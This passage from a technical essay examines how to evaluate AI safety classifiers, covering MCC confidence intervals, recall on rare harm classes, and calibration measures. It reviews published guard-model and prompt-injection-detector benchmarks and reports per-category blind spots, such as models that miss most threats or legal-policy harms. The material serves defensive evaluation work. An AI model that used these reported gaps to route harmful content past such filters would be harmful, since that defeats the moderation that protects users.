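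Tamura and colleagues checked the method by drawing 100,000 simulated tests from each of several known three-class matrices and counting how often the 95% interval contained the true value. In one matrix, the classes made up 77%, 17% and 6% of the items, and the classifier found only a third of the items in the smallest class.

| Items in the test | Multi-class MCC | Multi-class MCC with Fisher's z | Macro-averaged MCC | Macro-averaged MCC with Fisher's z |
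|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| 100 | 93.2% | 95.1% | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| 400 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| 800 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

With Fisher's z, the interval for the multi-class MCC is already accurate with 50 test items, of which an average of three belong to the smallest class. Three items are too few to estimate recall on that class well, but the interval is still accurate because the class has so little influence on the coefficient. The macro-averaged MCC gives the smallest class a third of the weight, and its intervals are too narrow until the test has several hundred items.

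Perfect results cause a separate problem. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) reports similar simulations for two classes. With 50 items, 10% of them positive, and a true MCC of 0.8, the simple interval contained the true value only 85.8% of the time. Fisher's z raised this to 94.1%, but that figure excludes the roughly 11% of simulated tests for which it gave no interval, nearly always because the classifier had made no errors and the observed MCC was exactly 1. These methods therefore can't measure the uncertainty of a perfect score on a small test, which is the kind of result a developer is most tempted to publish.

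Confidence intervals are still useful, because small differences in MCC can often be explained by chance. Itaya and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of programs that identify a type of DNA sequence, tested on 200 positive and 200 negative samples. The developers of the newest program had considered its results promising compared with those of earlier programs. The differences in MCC were not statistically significant for almost every possible overlap between the programs' errors.

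A significant difference in MCC can be unhelpful too. Tamura and colleagues compared a neural network with board-certified dermatologists at sorting skin lesions into six types. The network's multi-class MCC was 0.788 and the dermatologists' was 0.708, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.050 to 0.108. They concluded that the network was significantly better at the six-way task. But their table shows that the dermatologists recognized 340 melanomas and the network 327. The dermatologists' caution also led to 131 false alarms on ordinary moles, against the network's 42, which lowered their MCC. The gap of 13 among some 400 melanomas could be chance, but the interval for MCC doesn't help someone whose first concern is not to miss a melanoma.

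### A precise score and an unknown recall

On the constructed test of 10,000 items, classifier B has an MCC of 0.950, with a 95% interval of 0.940 to 0.959 by the delta method. If B had missed all ten weapons items instead of catching them, its MCC would have been 0.944, which is still inside that interval. Random variation in the other 9,990 items can therefore change the score by as much as missing every weapons item would.

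The uncertainty about the weapons class is much larger. If the true recall is r, the probability of catching k items out of k is r^k. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound after a perfect result is the value of r that makes this probability 5%, which is the k-th root of 0.05. For ten out of ten the bound is 74%, so B may miss about one weapons request in four.

| Items of the class, all detected | Recall the result supports | Miss rate it cannot exclude |
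|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Lovell and colleagues stress that the number of items in each class of interest is what matters, because even a large test set can contain few items from a rare class. They favour a Bayesian calculation that predicts how many items the classifier would detect in a future test. If a classifier detects all ten test items from a class, and every value of its recall was equally plausible beforehand, there is still a 48% chance that it would miss at least one of the next ten.

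To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test 299 items of the class with no misses, or 473 with one miss. Doing this for all fourteen of Llama Guard 3's hazard categories would take at least 4,186 harmful items. The items also have to be independent, because 299 paraphrases of 30 requests provide much weaker evidence than 299 separate requests.

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to find rare items. If one item in 1,000 is a weapons request, a developer would have to label about 299,000 items to expect 299 such requests. Seeking out rare items deliberately takes far less work, and the developer can then measure each class's recall on as many as possible. The resulting test set has an artificial mix, so its overall MCC doesn't reflect performance on real traffic, but the developer can recalculate the confusion matrix for whatever prevalence they expect.

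At this level of precision, labelling errors also limit what the test can measure. If 1% of the items labelled "weapons" are really harmless, a perfect classifier will appear to miss about three in 299. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 apparent failures of its multilingual safety classifier on an English-language benchmark. It judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that annotators had labelled harmful, such as obvious exaggeration, but that only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling errors. The reviewers had developed the classifier, so they had a motive to blame the labels. If their judgments are even roughly right, though, the benchmark overstates the number of misses about fourfold, and collecting more items with labels of the same quality would not correct this.

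## Why the coefficient says nothing about calibrated probabilities

A larger test set with cleaner labels makes the MCC more precise, but an operator still can't use it to check whether the probabilities behind a classifier's labels are calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the prompts given a 0.8 probability of harm are harmful. The MCC is calculated only from counts of labels, and very different probabilities can produce the same counts. Some people also call a score "calibrated" if it allows for chance, and the MCC is calibrated in this sense because random labels score 0.

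### Identical labels, different probabilities

Classifier A labels all ten weapons items in the constructed test as benign and gets everything else right, which gives it an MCC of 0.995. Suppose two models both produce exactly these labels, each by choosing the class it rates most probable.

The first model gives the ten weapons items and 12 benign items a weapons probability of 0.45 and a benign probability of 0.55. Its weapons probability for every other item is practically zero. The second model gives a weapons probability of 0.001 to all 9,010 items it labels benign.

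Both models have an MCC of 0.995, but an operator can fix only the first by setting a threshold on the weapons probability. Flagging every item above 0.4 catches all ten weapons items and adds 12 false alarms. With the second model, any threshold low enough to catch even one weapons item would also flag all 9,000 benign items.

Both models are also well calibrated. Of the 22 items with a weapons probability of 0.45, ten (45%) concern weapons, and of the 9,010 items with a probability of 0.001, ten (0.11%) do. An evaluator who reported the MCC and a measure of calibration would therefore still miss the difference between the models.

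Real detectors differ in a similar way. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, compared detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger of two Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifiers missed 93% of the attacks in a test of 47,611 items and gave those it missed an average attack probability of 0.011. Jev, a commercial model trained to produce probabilities that software can act on, missed 65% and gave those an average of 0.163. Jev also scored a random attack above a random benign item 87% of the time, against 76% for Prompt Guard, so a lower threshold would help Jev more.

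### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the items into bins by confidence, the probability that the classifier gave to the label it chose. In each bin b, the evaluator compares the average confidence, conf_b, with the share of labels that are correct, acc_b. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of items n_b in each bin:

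ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Classifier B catches every weapons item but also labels 100 benign items as weapons. Suppose its confidence is 0.90 whenever it predicts "weapons" and 0.99 otherwise.

| Label chosen | Items | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, harassment or self-harm | 9,890 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Weapons | 110 | 0.90 | 9.1% | 0.809 | 0.0089 |

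The ECE is 0.019, which most people would consider very good. Yet B assigns its "weapons" label with 90% confidence and is right 9% of the time.

If a classifier's confidence is higher than its accuracy in every bin, the ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The ECE then can't exceed the classifier's error rate, so it can be low just because the classifier makes few errors.

The number of bins also affects the result. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* points out that too many bins on a small test set exaggerate the error, while a single bin can reduce it to zero. Researchers usually choose between 10 and 15, without much justification.

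### Calibration for one class at a time

B's overall ECE is low because only 110 of the 10,000 items are in the bin with the large gap. *Socrates Loss* (2026) warns that large classes can hide miscalibration in small ones in this way. *TCE* (2023) found a related problem on two datasets with very unequal classes, where most predictions fell into a single bin. On one of these datasets, several models had a small ECE, but the paper's own test-based measure showed that none of them was well calibrated.

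Class-wise calibration is meant to correct this. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines the error for class j as a two-class ECE, calculated from every item's probability for that class with all other classes treated as one. An evaluator can then average these errors over the classes or report the largest.

If B's weapons probabilities are practically zero on all the items it gives other labels, their class-wise error is 0.0089. That is even smaller than the overall figure, but about nine times the prevalence of weapons items (0.001). A separate figure for each class is useful mainly because it can be compared with the prevalence of that class. Taken at face value, it would favour the wrong classifier, since a model that gave every item a weapons probability of zero would have a class-wise error of only 0.001. *Classifier Calibration* notes that a model that always gives the class proportions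 has an error of zero.

Some researchers instead split the test by true class. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) describes this version and reports that the error on minority classes can be much worse than the overall figure. It also describes an average weighted by class frequency, which would again give weapons items 0.1% of the weight. Splitting by true class also counts ordinary misses as miscalibration. The first model in the earlier example has a confidence of 0.55 on ten weapons items and gets them all wrong, so its error for that class is 0.55, even though its probabilities are right.

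### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule gives each probability a penalty that is lowest on average when the probability is the true one. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the item belongs to the class and 0 if not. If the true probability is q and the classifier gives p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

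The last term doesn't depend on p, so the classifier does best by giving p = q. Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, uses the penalty −ln p for an item in the class and −ln(1 − p) for one outside it. Its expected value is also lowest at p = q.

The Brier score and cross-entropy differ in how they penalise confident mistakes. A weapons item that is given a 0.45 probability of being in the weapons class adds 0.30 to the Brier total and 0.80 to the cross-entropy total. At a probability of 0.001, it adds 1.00 and 6.9. At zero, the Brier penalty is still 1, but the cross-entropy penalty is infinite. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* therefore prefers cross-entropy where extreme errors could have extreme consequences, such as when a tumour detector sometimes assigns zero probability to a real tumour.

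Both rules distinguish between the two models that share classifier A's labels. The figures below are for weapons against everything else, except the MCC, which covers all four classes.

| | Weapons items at 0.45 | Weapons items at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-class MCC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Calibration error | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score | 0.00055 | 0.00100 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0015 | 0.0078 |
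| Cross-entropy relative to a constant guess | 0.19 | 0.99 |

The last row gives each model's cross-entropy divided by that of a program that ignores the input and always predicts the true prevalence, 0.001. A value near 1, like the second model's, means that the model's weapons probabilities are nearly useless.

### Calibration loss

A classifier may have a poor cross-entropy because it cannot separate the classes, or because it separates them well but assigns the wrong probabilities. Luciana Ferrer's *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends distinguishing these causes by calculating the calibration loss. This is how much the score under a proper scoring rule improves when the evaluator adjusts the probabilities with a function fitted on held-out data.

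The most common adjustment is temperature scaling. For two classes, it converts a probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the labels at a threshold of 0.5 and the MCC stay the same.

Lan and colleagues fitted T on separate data, so their figures are enough to calculate a real calibration loss. Temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy of the larger Prompt Guard classifier from 5.06 to 1.10, so its calibration loss is 3.96, or 78% of the original cross-entropy. Its miss and false-alarm rates imply an MCC of about −0.04 both before and after scaling. Jev, which they did not rescale, has a much better MCC of about 0.21, but its cross-entropy of 1.43 is worse than that of the rescaled Prompt Guard.

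Even 1.10 is a bad result. Attacks made up 88% of the test, and a program that gave every item a 0.88 probability of being an attack would have a cross-entropy of 0.36. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers assembled the mix and it doesn't resemble natural traffic. But it proves that a better adjustment existed for this test, so the true calibration loss is larger than 3.96. Ferrer acknowledges that the estimate always depends on how good the adjustment is.

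*PIDS-Bench* (2026), which also tests prompt-injection detectors, illustrates why the loss can be more informative than the ECE. Temperature scaling more than halved one detector's ECE, from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but its Brier score barely moved. The detector already separated the classes almost perfectly and had little miscalibration to remove. Its probabilities were hardly more useful after scaling, and false alarms on difficult benign prompts were unchanged.

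Ferrer goes further and argues that calibration measures should only guide development, by showing whether an adjustment is worth adding. Ferrer sees no reason to choose a finished system with a lower calibration error over one with a better proper score. The two models with A's labels support this view, since both have negligible calibration errors.

### From probabilities to a threshold

The practical value of calibrated probabilities is that they turn a judgment about costs directly into a threshold. Suppose an item has a probability p of being harmful. Passing it has an expected cost of p × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, where c_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

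p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

This is the source of the earlier 5% threshold for an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With the first model above, that threshold flags the 22 items at 0.45 and catches every weapons request. With the second model, it flags nothing, which is the less harmful choice when a model can't distinguish weapons requests from benign items. Finding the threshold with the best MCC requires trying many thresholds on labelled data.

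The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated for the mix of items expected in use and spread over a range of values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a classifier that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only classifier had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning classifier, 99.8% of the probabilities were at 0 or 1, so an operator had almost nothing to adjust. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of benign items, the reasoning classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

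Some systems can also send uncertain items to a slower reviewer. Lan and colleagues used a large language model as the reviewer and found that no detector brought the overall miss rate down to 1% until more than 91.8% of the inputs went to review. Even then, the combined system blocked at least 40% of benign inputs. Temperature scaling did not change the Prompt Guard results because it does not change how items rank by uncertainty.

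### Studies of guard models

Risk classifiers built on language models are often called guard models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of their calibration, covers nine models and 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was WildGuard's 14.4% for prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% for responses, and the highest was about 28% for both tasks. Liu and colleagues describe anything above 10% as poor. Most of the models they examined closely made the majority of their predictions with at least 90% confidence.

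Their most striking example is WildGuard, which had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on prompts designed to get past safety training. The example is weak evidence that accurate guard models are overconfident. If harmful is the positive class, an F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, and overconfidence can't raise the ECE above the error rate. Either WildGuard was strongly underconfident on these prompts or the two figures come from different calculations.

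Liu and colleagues tried three ways to improve calibration without retraining. They fitted temperature scaling on one small dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, but never by more than 3.3 percentage points. Contextual calibration divides each probability by the one the model gives to blank text, to remove any bias towards one answer. It lowered ECE on prompts for five of the six models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled items, and usually did worse than contextual calibration on prompts. Unlike temperature scaling, contextual and batch calibration can change the predicted labels and therefore the MCC.

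Newer guard models still vary widely. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing models with their own LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how well a text fits each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The F1 averages below cover six datasets. The averages in the other columns also include a set of harmless prompts.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
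| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.85 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.85 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.83 | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.76 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.36 | 0.161 | 0.51 |

Qwen3Guard has a better F1 than Llama Guard 3 but a worse ECE. ShieldGemma's F1 is less than half of NemoGuard's, yet their cross-entropies are almost equal. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have nearly the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's cross-entropy is more than three times as high, which suggests that it sometimes assigns extremely high probability to the wrong label. LLaDA-Guard has the best F1, ECE and cross-entropy, so one model can produce both good labels and good probabilities, though its developers ran the comparison.

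### Labels, calibration and ranking on the same items

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) designed a benchmark that measures three things separately on the same items: whether a model tends towards false alarms or misses, whether its probabilities are calibrated, and whether its least confident answers are the ones most likely to be wrong. Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks. Roughly half the items were harmful, and each model had to choose whether to flag each one. Hu used the probability the model gave to its chosen answer as its confidence.

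To measure the third property, Hu sorted the items by confidence, calculated the error rate among the most confident ones, and averaged this rate over all possible cut-offs. This average is the ranking error in the table, and lower is better. The MCC column is calculated from the published error rates, assuming classes of equal size.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | MCC | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Ranking error |
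|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.73 | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.67 | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.59 | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.40 | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.300 |

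OLMo and the larger Qwen model have almost the same ECE, but OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items and its MCC is 0.33 lower. OLMo's confidence also predicts its errors poorly. If human reviewers took the less confident half of each model's items, the error rate on the rest would fall only from 32% to 25% for OLMo, but from 14% to 4% for the larger Qwen model.

For the other five models, the ECE and the MCC give the same ranking, probably because these models are very confident almost regardless of accuracy. Average confidence across all six was 94%, while average accuracy was 74%. When a model is nearly always certain, its ECE is close to its error rate and adds little information beyond the labels. Temperature scaling removes much of this effect. It reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and moved Mistral from fifth to first in the ECE ranking without changing any labels.

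Hu fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, which are large corrections. At Gemma's temperature of 6.2, a harm probability of 0.001 becomes about 0.25. An operator who applied a 5% threshold to Gemma's original probabilities would pass such an item, although about a quarter of similar items in a balanced test would be harmful.

Hu also computed the ECE separately for each true class. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, while OLMo's was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. These failures are not visible in the overall ECE, but the separate figures mostly repeat the information in the miss and false-alarm rates, as a split by true class tends to do.

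OLMo is a fragile example, however, because its results changed sharply when Hu swapped the letters that stood for the two answers. Its miss rate on one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Comparing two measures of confidence within each model doesn't depend on OLMo. Hu read the answer probabilities and also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities for all six models but worse at identifying errors, although the labels were the same.

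Among the four dedicated guard models tested on six of the benchmarks, Aegis and Llama Guard 3 have almost the same MCC (about 0.65 and 0.64 by the same calculation), but Aegis's ECE is about half as large (0.076 against 0.155). Part of Aegis's advantage may come from training data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. On average, the guard models had fewer false alarms and lower calibration errors than the general models, but ShieldGemma 9B missed half of the harmful items.

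Hu, Liu and colleagues, and Lek and colleagues all merged every harm category into one and scored harmful against harmless content. Their results therefore don't show whether a probability of 0.3 for weapons is as reliable as a probability of 0.3 for harassment.

A classifier's labels can change without its calibration changing, and vice versa, so neither the MCC nor the ECE can serve as a proxy for the other. Temperature scaling improves calibration without affecting the MCC. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that robustness training raised the F1 of Granite Guardian models and left their calibration about as good as before. A program that predicts the true class proportions as the probabilities for every item has an ECE of 0 and an MCC of 0, while a classifier that labels everything correctly with only 55% confidence has an MCC of 1 and an ECE of 0.45.

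## What safety classifiers report, and what per-category results show

Accuracy was the most common measure in the surveys of machine learning in general, but people who evaluate risk classifiers may have different habits. Of nine recent evaluations of risk classifiers, four report F1 first, three accuracy and two recall. Only one includes the MCC, in an appendix. Nine evaluations are too few to establish how often the field uses each measure or whether practice is changing, but they do show how much a reader can learn about individual harm categories from the figures reported first.

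### Nine evaluations

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on three public sets of prompts, and also gives recall and specificity. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, lead with F1 for 18 guard models, which they tested on prompts and on other models' reasoning and answers to them. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, give F1 and recall for 19 models on a dataset of more than 100,000 items, which they generated from the safety policies of eight fields, such as law, finance and social media. Lek and colleagues use F1 alongside calibration measures.

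Kang and colleagues say they avoided measures based on probabilities because several commercial guards return only labels, and because they saw no clear evidence that the other guards' probabilities are calibrated.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) rank 14 guard models by recall in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, because they regard missed harm as worse than a false alarm. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares how much harm each model catches at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

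The three evaluations that lead with accuracy test more than whether a model can tell safe from unsafe. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that label text according to policies an operator supplies. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for robots that judges whether the robot's next action is risky in a given scene and names one of seven kinds of risk. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests how well three models that handle images and text judge the hazards in 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh.

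| Evaluation | Leading measure | Share of harmful items | Results by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Average F1 | 7% to 44% | None |
| Wu and colleagues | F1 | 57% of prompts | One F1 for naming the category |
| Kang and colleagues | F1, with recall | About half | F1 and recall by field |
| Lek and colleagues | F1 | Varies by dataset | None, all harms merged |
| Harsh and colleagues | Recall | 55% | Recall for eight categories |
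| *Iris Content Guard* | Recall at 5% false alarms | Does not affect the measure | Recall for 14 categories |
| OpenAI | Exact-match accuracy | Not stated | None for labelling |
| Choi and colleagues | Accuracy | About half | Charts for seven kinds of risk |
| Al Maruf and colleagues | Accuracy | 89% | Recall for the most severe cases |

Most of these tests contain a far larger share of harmful content than ordinary traffic does. The exception is ToxicChat, one of the three sets that Artificial Analysis used, which consists of real prompts to a public chatbot. *SafeRoute* (2025) counts 362 harmful prompts among ToxicChat's 5,083, or 7%. By its counts, the share is 31% in a test set that OpenAI published and 45% in HarmBench. The share can also differ between sources that use the same named test set. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450 (44%) in Artificial Analysis's comparison, but 78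 harmful items out of 446 (17%) in *SafeRoute*.

### What the leading figures reward

F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. If that share is P, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 2P/(1 + P). Its F1 would be 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on Artificial Analysis's version of XSTest, while its MCC would be 0 on both. On the prompts in *TRACE*, its F1 would be about 0.7, and five of the 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested scored 0.67 or less.

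Artificial Analysis weights each dataset equally in its average so that ToxicChat, which has 70% of the prompts, does not dominate. This average combines datasets on which the same F1 reflects very different performance. Artificial Analysis advises operators in high-stakes fields that recall on the harms specific to their field matters more than overall F1. Its comparison has no results by harm category, so operators would need to measure that recall themselves.

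OpenAI's headline metric is much stricter than ordinary accuracy, because its evaluators gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. With ten policies, a model that judged each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would be fully correct on only about 60% of items. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was trained from. On two public datasets with merged labels, the safeguard model's F1 was only about 2.5 points higher. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but merging the labels may hide a real difference in how well the two models apply separate policies.

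OpenAI also publishes tables showing how often the models avoided giving an unsafe answer in categories such as self-harm and violent wrongdoing when used as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. These figures don't measure the models' recall on self-harm or violence as classifiers.

Accuracy can also leave out the items that a classifier missed. When Choi and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy at naming the type of risk, they count only the scenes that it has already recognized as risky. If a model never recognized chemical hazards as risks, those scenes would be left out and could not lower its score. General-purpose models did under-detect chemical exposure, contamination and crushing, and favoured more visible dangers such as fire. On the simpler question of whether an action is risky, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on the real photographs, 58.4%, but it classified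 83.3% of benign scenes as risky.

Evaluators also differ on what to do when a classifier gives no usable answer. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which covers 35 models and 44 datasets, grades each model only on the items for which it returned a verdict. This removed at most 421 of 1,709 items from a model's score. Compared with counting such failures as errors, the rule can raise a score but never lower it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), which compares automated judges of AI agents, reports the share of items that received a verdict and does not treat an abstention as a finding of no harm. A deployed filter has to pass or block every item, so an operator needs to know what share of items get no verdict and what the system will do with them.

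Some averages make a weak result more visible. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of guard models, takes the harmonic mean of scores within each group of related datasets and the geometric mean across groups. If a model scored 0.9 on nine datasets in a group and 0.1 on a tenth, the ordinary average would be 0.82 but the harmonic mean would be 0.50. Each score covers a whole dataset, such as a test of attempts to get around safety training, so poor detection of a harm category that is rare in every dataset can still have little effect on the average.

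### Why the multi-class coefficient seldom fits

The multi-class MCC requires every item to have exactly one true class and one predicted class, but many guard models don't assign classes this way. Some return only "safe" or "unsafe", so their confusion matrix is two by two and only the binary MCC applies. Others are multi-label, meaning they score each category separately and can assign several to the same item. A message can be both a threat and hate speech, and an evaluator who allowed only one label would have to count one of these correct answers as an error. The model in *Iris Content Guard* outputs 14 separate scores, and DuoGuard, one of the guards that Harsh and colleagues tested, outputs 12.

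Evaluators often reduce multi-label results to two classes. Harsh and colleagues count an item as unsafe if any of DuoGuard's 12 probabilities exceeds 0.5. *ShieldGemma* (2024) predicts each harm separately and then combines the predictions into one label for OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose category definitions differ from its own. Lek and colleagues also merge all harms, as does Hu. Merging lets evaluators compare guards with different categories, but it hides which harms a guard misses.

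Gorodkin's geometry could be extended to several labels per item. Each row of the two tables would have a 1 for every category that applies, and a benign item would have only 0s. As with single labels, the cosine between the centred tables would average 0 for random labels, but each category's contribution would depend on its size. On the constructed test, classifier A, which misses every weapons item, would still score higher than classifier B (0.995 against 0.951).

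A separate binary MCC for each category avoids this problem, and anyone can calculate it from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* reports these four counts alongside the F1 scores for deliberate misuse, prompt injection and model misbehaviour.

### Similar coefficients, different blind spots

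Of the nine evaluations, only the one by Harsh and colleagues includes published MCCs, and it also gives recall by category for the same models. Its 79,331 items, of which 43,393 are unsafe, come from four public datasets. The MCC is binary, with items classed as safe or unsafe. The false-alarm rates in the table below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Guard model | MCC | Overall recall | False alarms | Recall on self-harm | Lowest recall in any category |
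|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 0.46 | 77% | 31% | 93% | 61% (threats) |
| Granite Guardian | 0.43 | 69% | 25% | 93% | 52% (threats) |
| WildGuard | 0.41 | 74% | 33% | 96% | 56% (profanity) |
| Qwen Guard | 0.40 | 84% | 46% | 98% | 73% (threats) |
| DuoGuard | 0.39 | 64% | 24% | 88% | 24% (threats) |
| MD-Judge | 0.39 | 71% | 31% | 99% | 43% (profanity) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.36 | 45% | 12% | 96% | 14% (profanity) |
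| Llama Guard 4 | 0.26 | 33% | 11% | 82% | 12% (profanity) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.24 | 25% | 7% | 61% | 9% (profanity) |

Qwen Guard, DuoGuard and MD-Judge have nearly the same MCC, between 0.394 and 0.400, but DuoGuard misses 76% of threats, while MD-Judge misses 32% and Qwen Guard 27%. An operator whose main concern is threats would rule out DuoGuard because of its low recall for that category.

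The MCC exposes a weakness in ranking by recall, which would put a program that flagged everything first. Qwen Guard leads the recall ranking with 84%, but it flags two-thirds of the benchmark. PoliteGuard, a model that detects impolite language, ranks two places above ShieldGemma, with a recall of 59% compared with 45%. But PoliteGuard also flags 54% of the safe items, and its MCC is only 0.05.

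Recall and the MCC can move in opposite directions when one of Qwen Guard's labels is counted differently. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have fallen from 84% to 47% and the false-alarm rate from 46% to 7%. The published figures imply that the MCC would have risen from 0.40 to 0.44. Qwen Guard would have dropped from first place to tenth on recall but climbed from fifth to second on the MCC. Harsh and colleagues prefer the setting that catches more harm, but a consumer chat service might well prefer the one that raises fewer false alarms.

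Self-harm is the rarest category in the benchmark, with 173 items, but it has the highest average recall, 78%. Threats have the lowest, 43%, so a rare category is not necessarily hard to detect. But if Nemotron Safety had missed all 173 self-harm items instead of 12, its MCC would have fallen only from 0.462 to 0.458, and it would still have ranked first.

### How far to trust these figures

The coefficients are low partly because the labels are questionable. All the safe items, and most of the unsafe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments with continuations. Harsh and colleagues labelled a fragment unsafe if the average automated toxicity score of the fragment and its continuation exceeded 0.5, but they tested the guards only on the fragments. A guard may therefore be marked wrong for missing toxicity in a continuation it never received.

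The results also depend on the cut-off of 0.5. About 91% of the benchmark would count as unsafe at a cut-off of 0.3, and about 24% at 0.7. Nemotron Safety's answers would be the same in each case, but the MCC implied by its published precision and recall is 0.31 at a cut-off of 0.3, 0.46 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 0.7. Changing the definition of harm by moving the cut-off therefore changes the coefficient by more than the gap between Nemotron Safety and MD-Judge.

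Harsh and colleagues also report a confusion matrix for each model, in percentages. Of the 14 matrices, 13 show more false alarms than the paper's precision figures imply. Llama Guard's matrix gives an MCC of 0.07, but its reported precision and recall give 0.26, which matches the reported MCC. The reported precision, recall, accuracy and MCC agree with one another, so the error is probably in the matrices.

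Results for a single model also vary widely between tests. The smaller, 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard model has an F1 of 0.80 on ToxicChat in OpenAI's report and 0.87 on the prompts that Wu and colleagues used. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, its F1 was only 0.38, and it missed 75% of the unsafe items. The model follows a written policy, and each group of evaluators wrote its own, so the F1 depends on the policy's wording as well as on the test items and the model.

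### Averages that conceal a near-total failure

Averages over fields can hide larger gaps. Llama Guard 4 has an average recall of 40% across the 12 parts of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. It catches 76% of the harmful items about cybersecurity, but fewer than 4% of those based on the European Union's AI Act or its data-protection law, the GDPR. Earlier versions of Llama Guard did much better on both laws.

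| Recall | Social media messages | EU AI Act | GDPR | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36% | 53% | 60% | 36% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 39% | 25% | 8% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 4% | 3% | 29% | 76% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% | 79% | 88% | 55% | 90% |

Llama Guard appears to improve with each version if it is tested only on social media messages. More generally, Kang and colleagues found that later models in a series cover more kinds of risk but may do worse on common ones. They also found that guards tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms.

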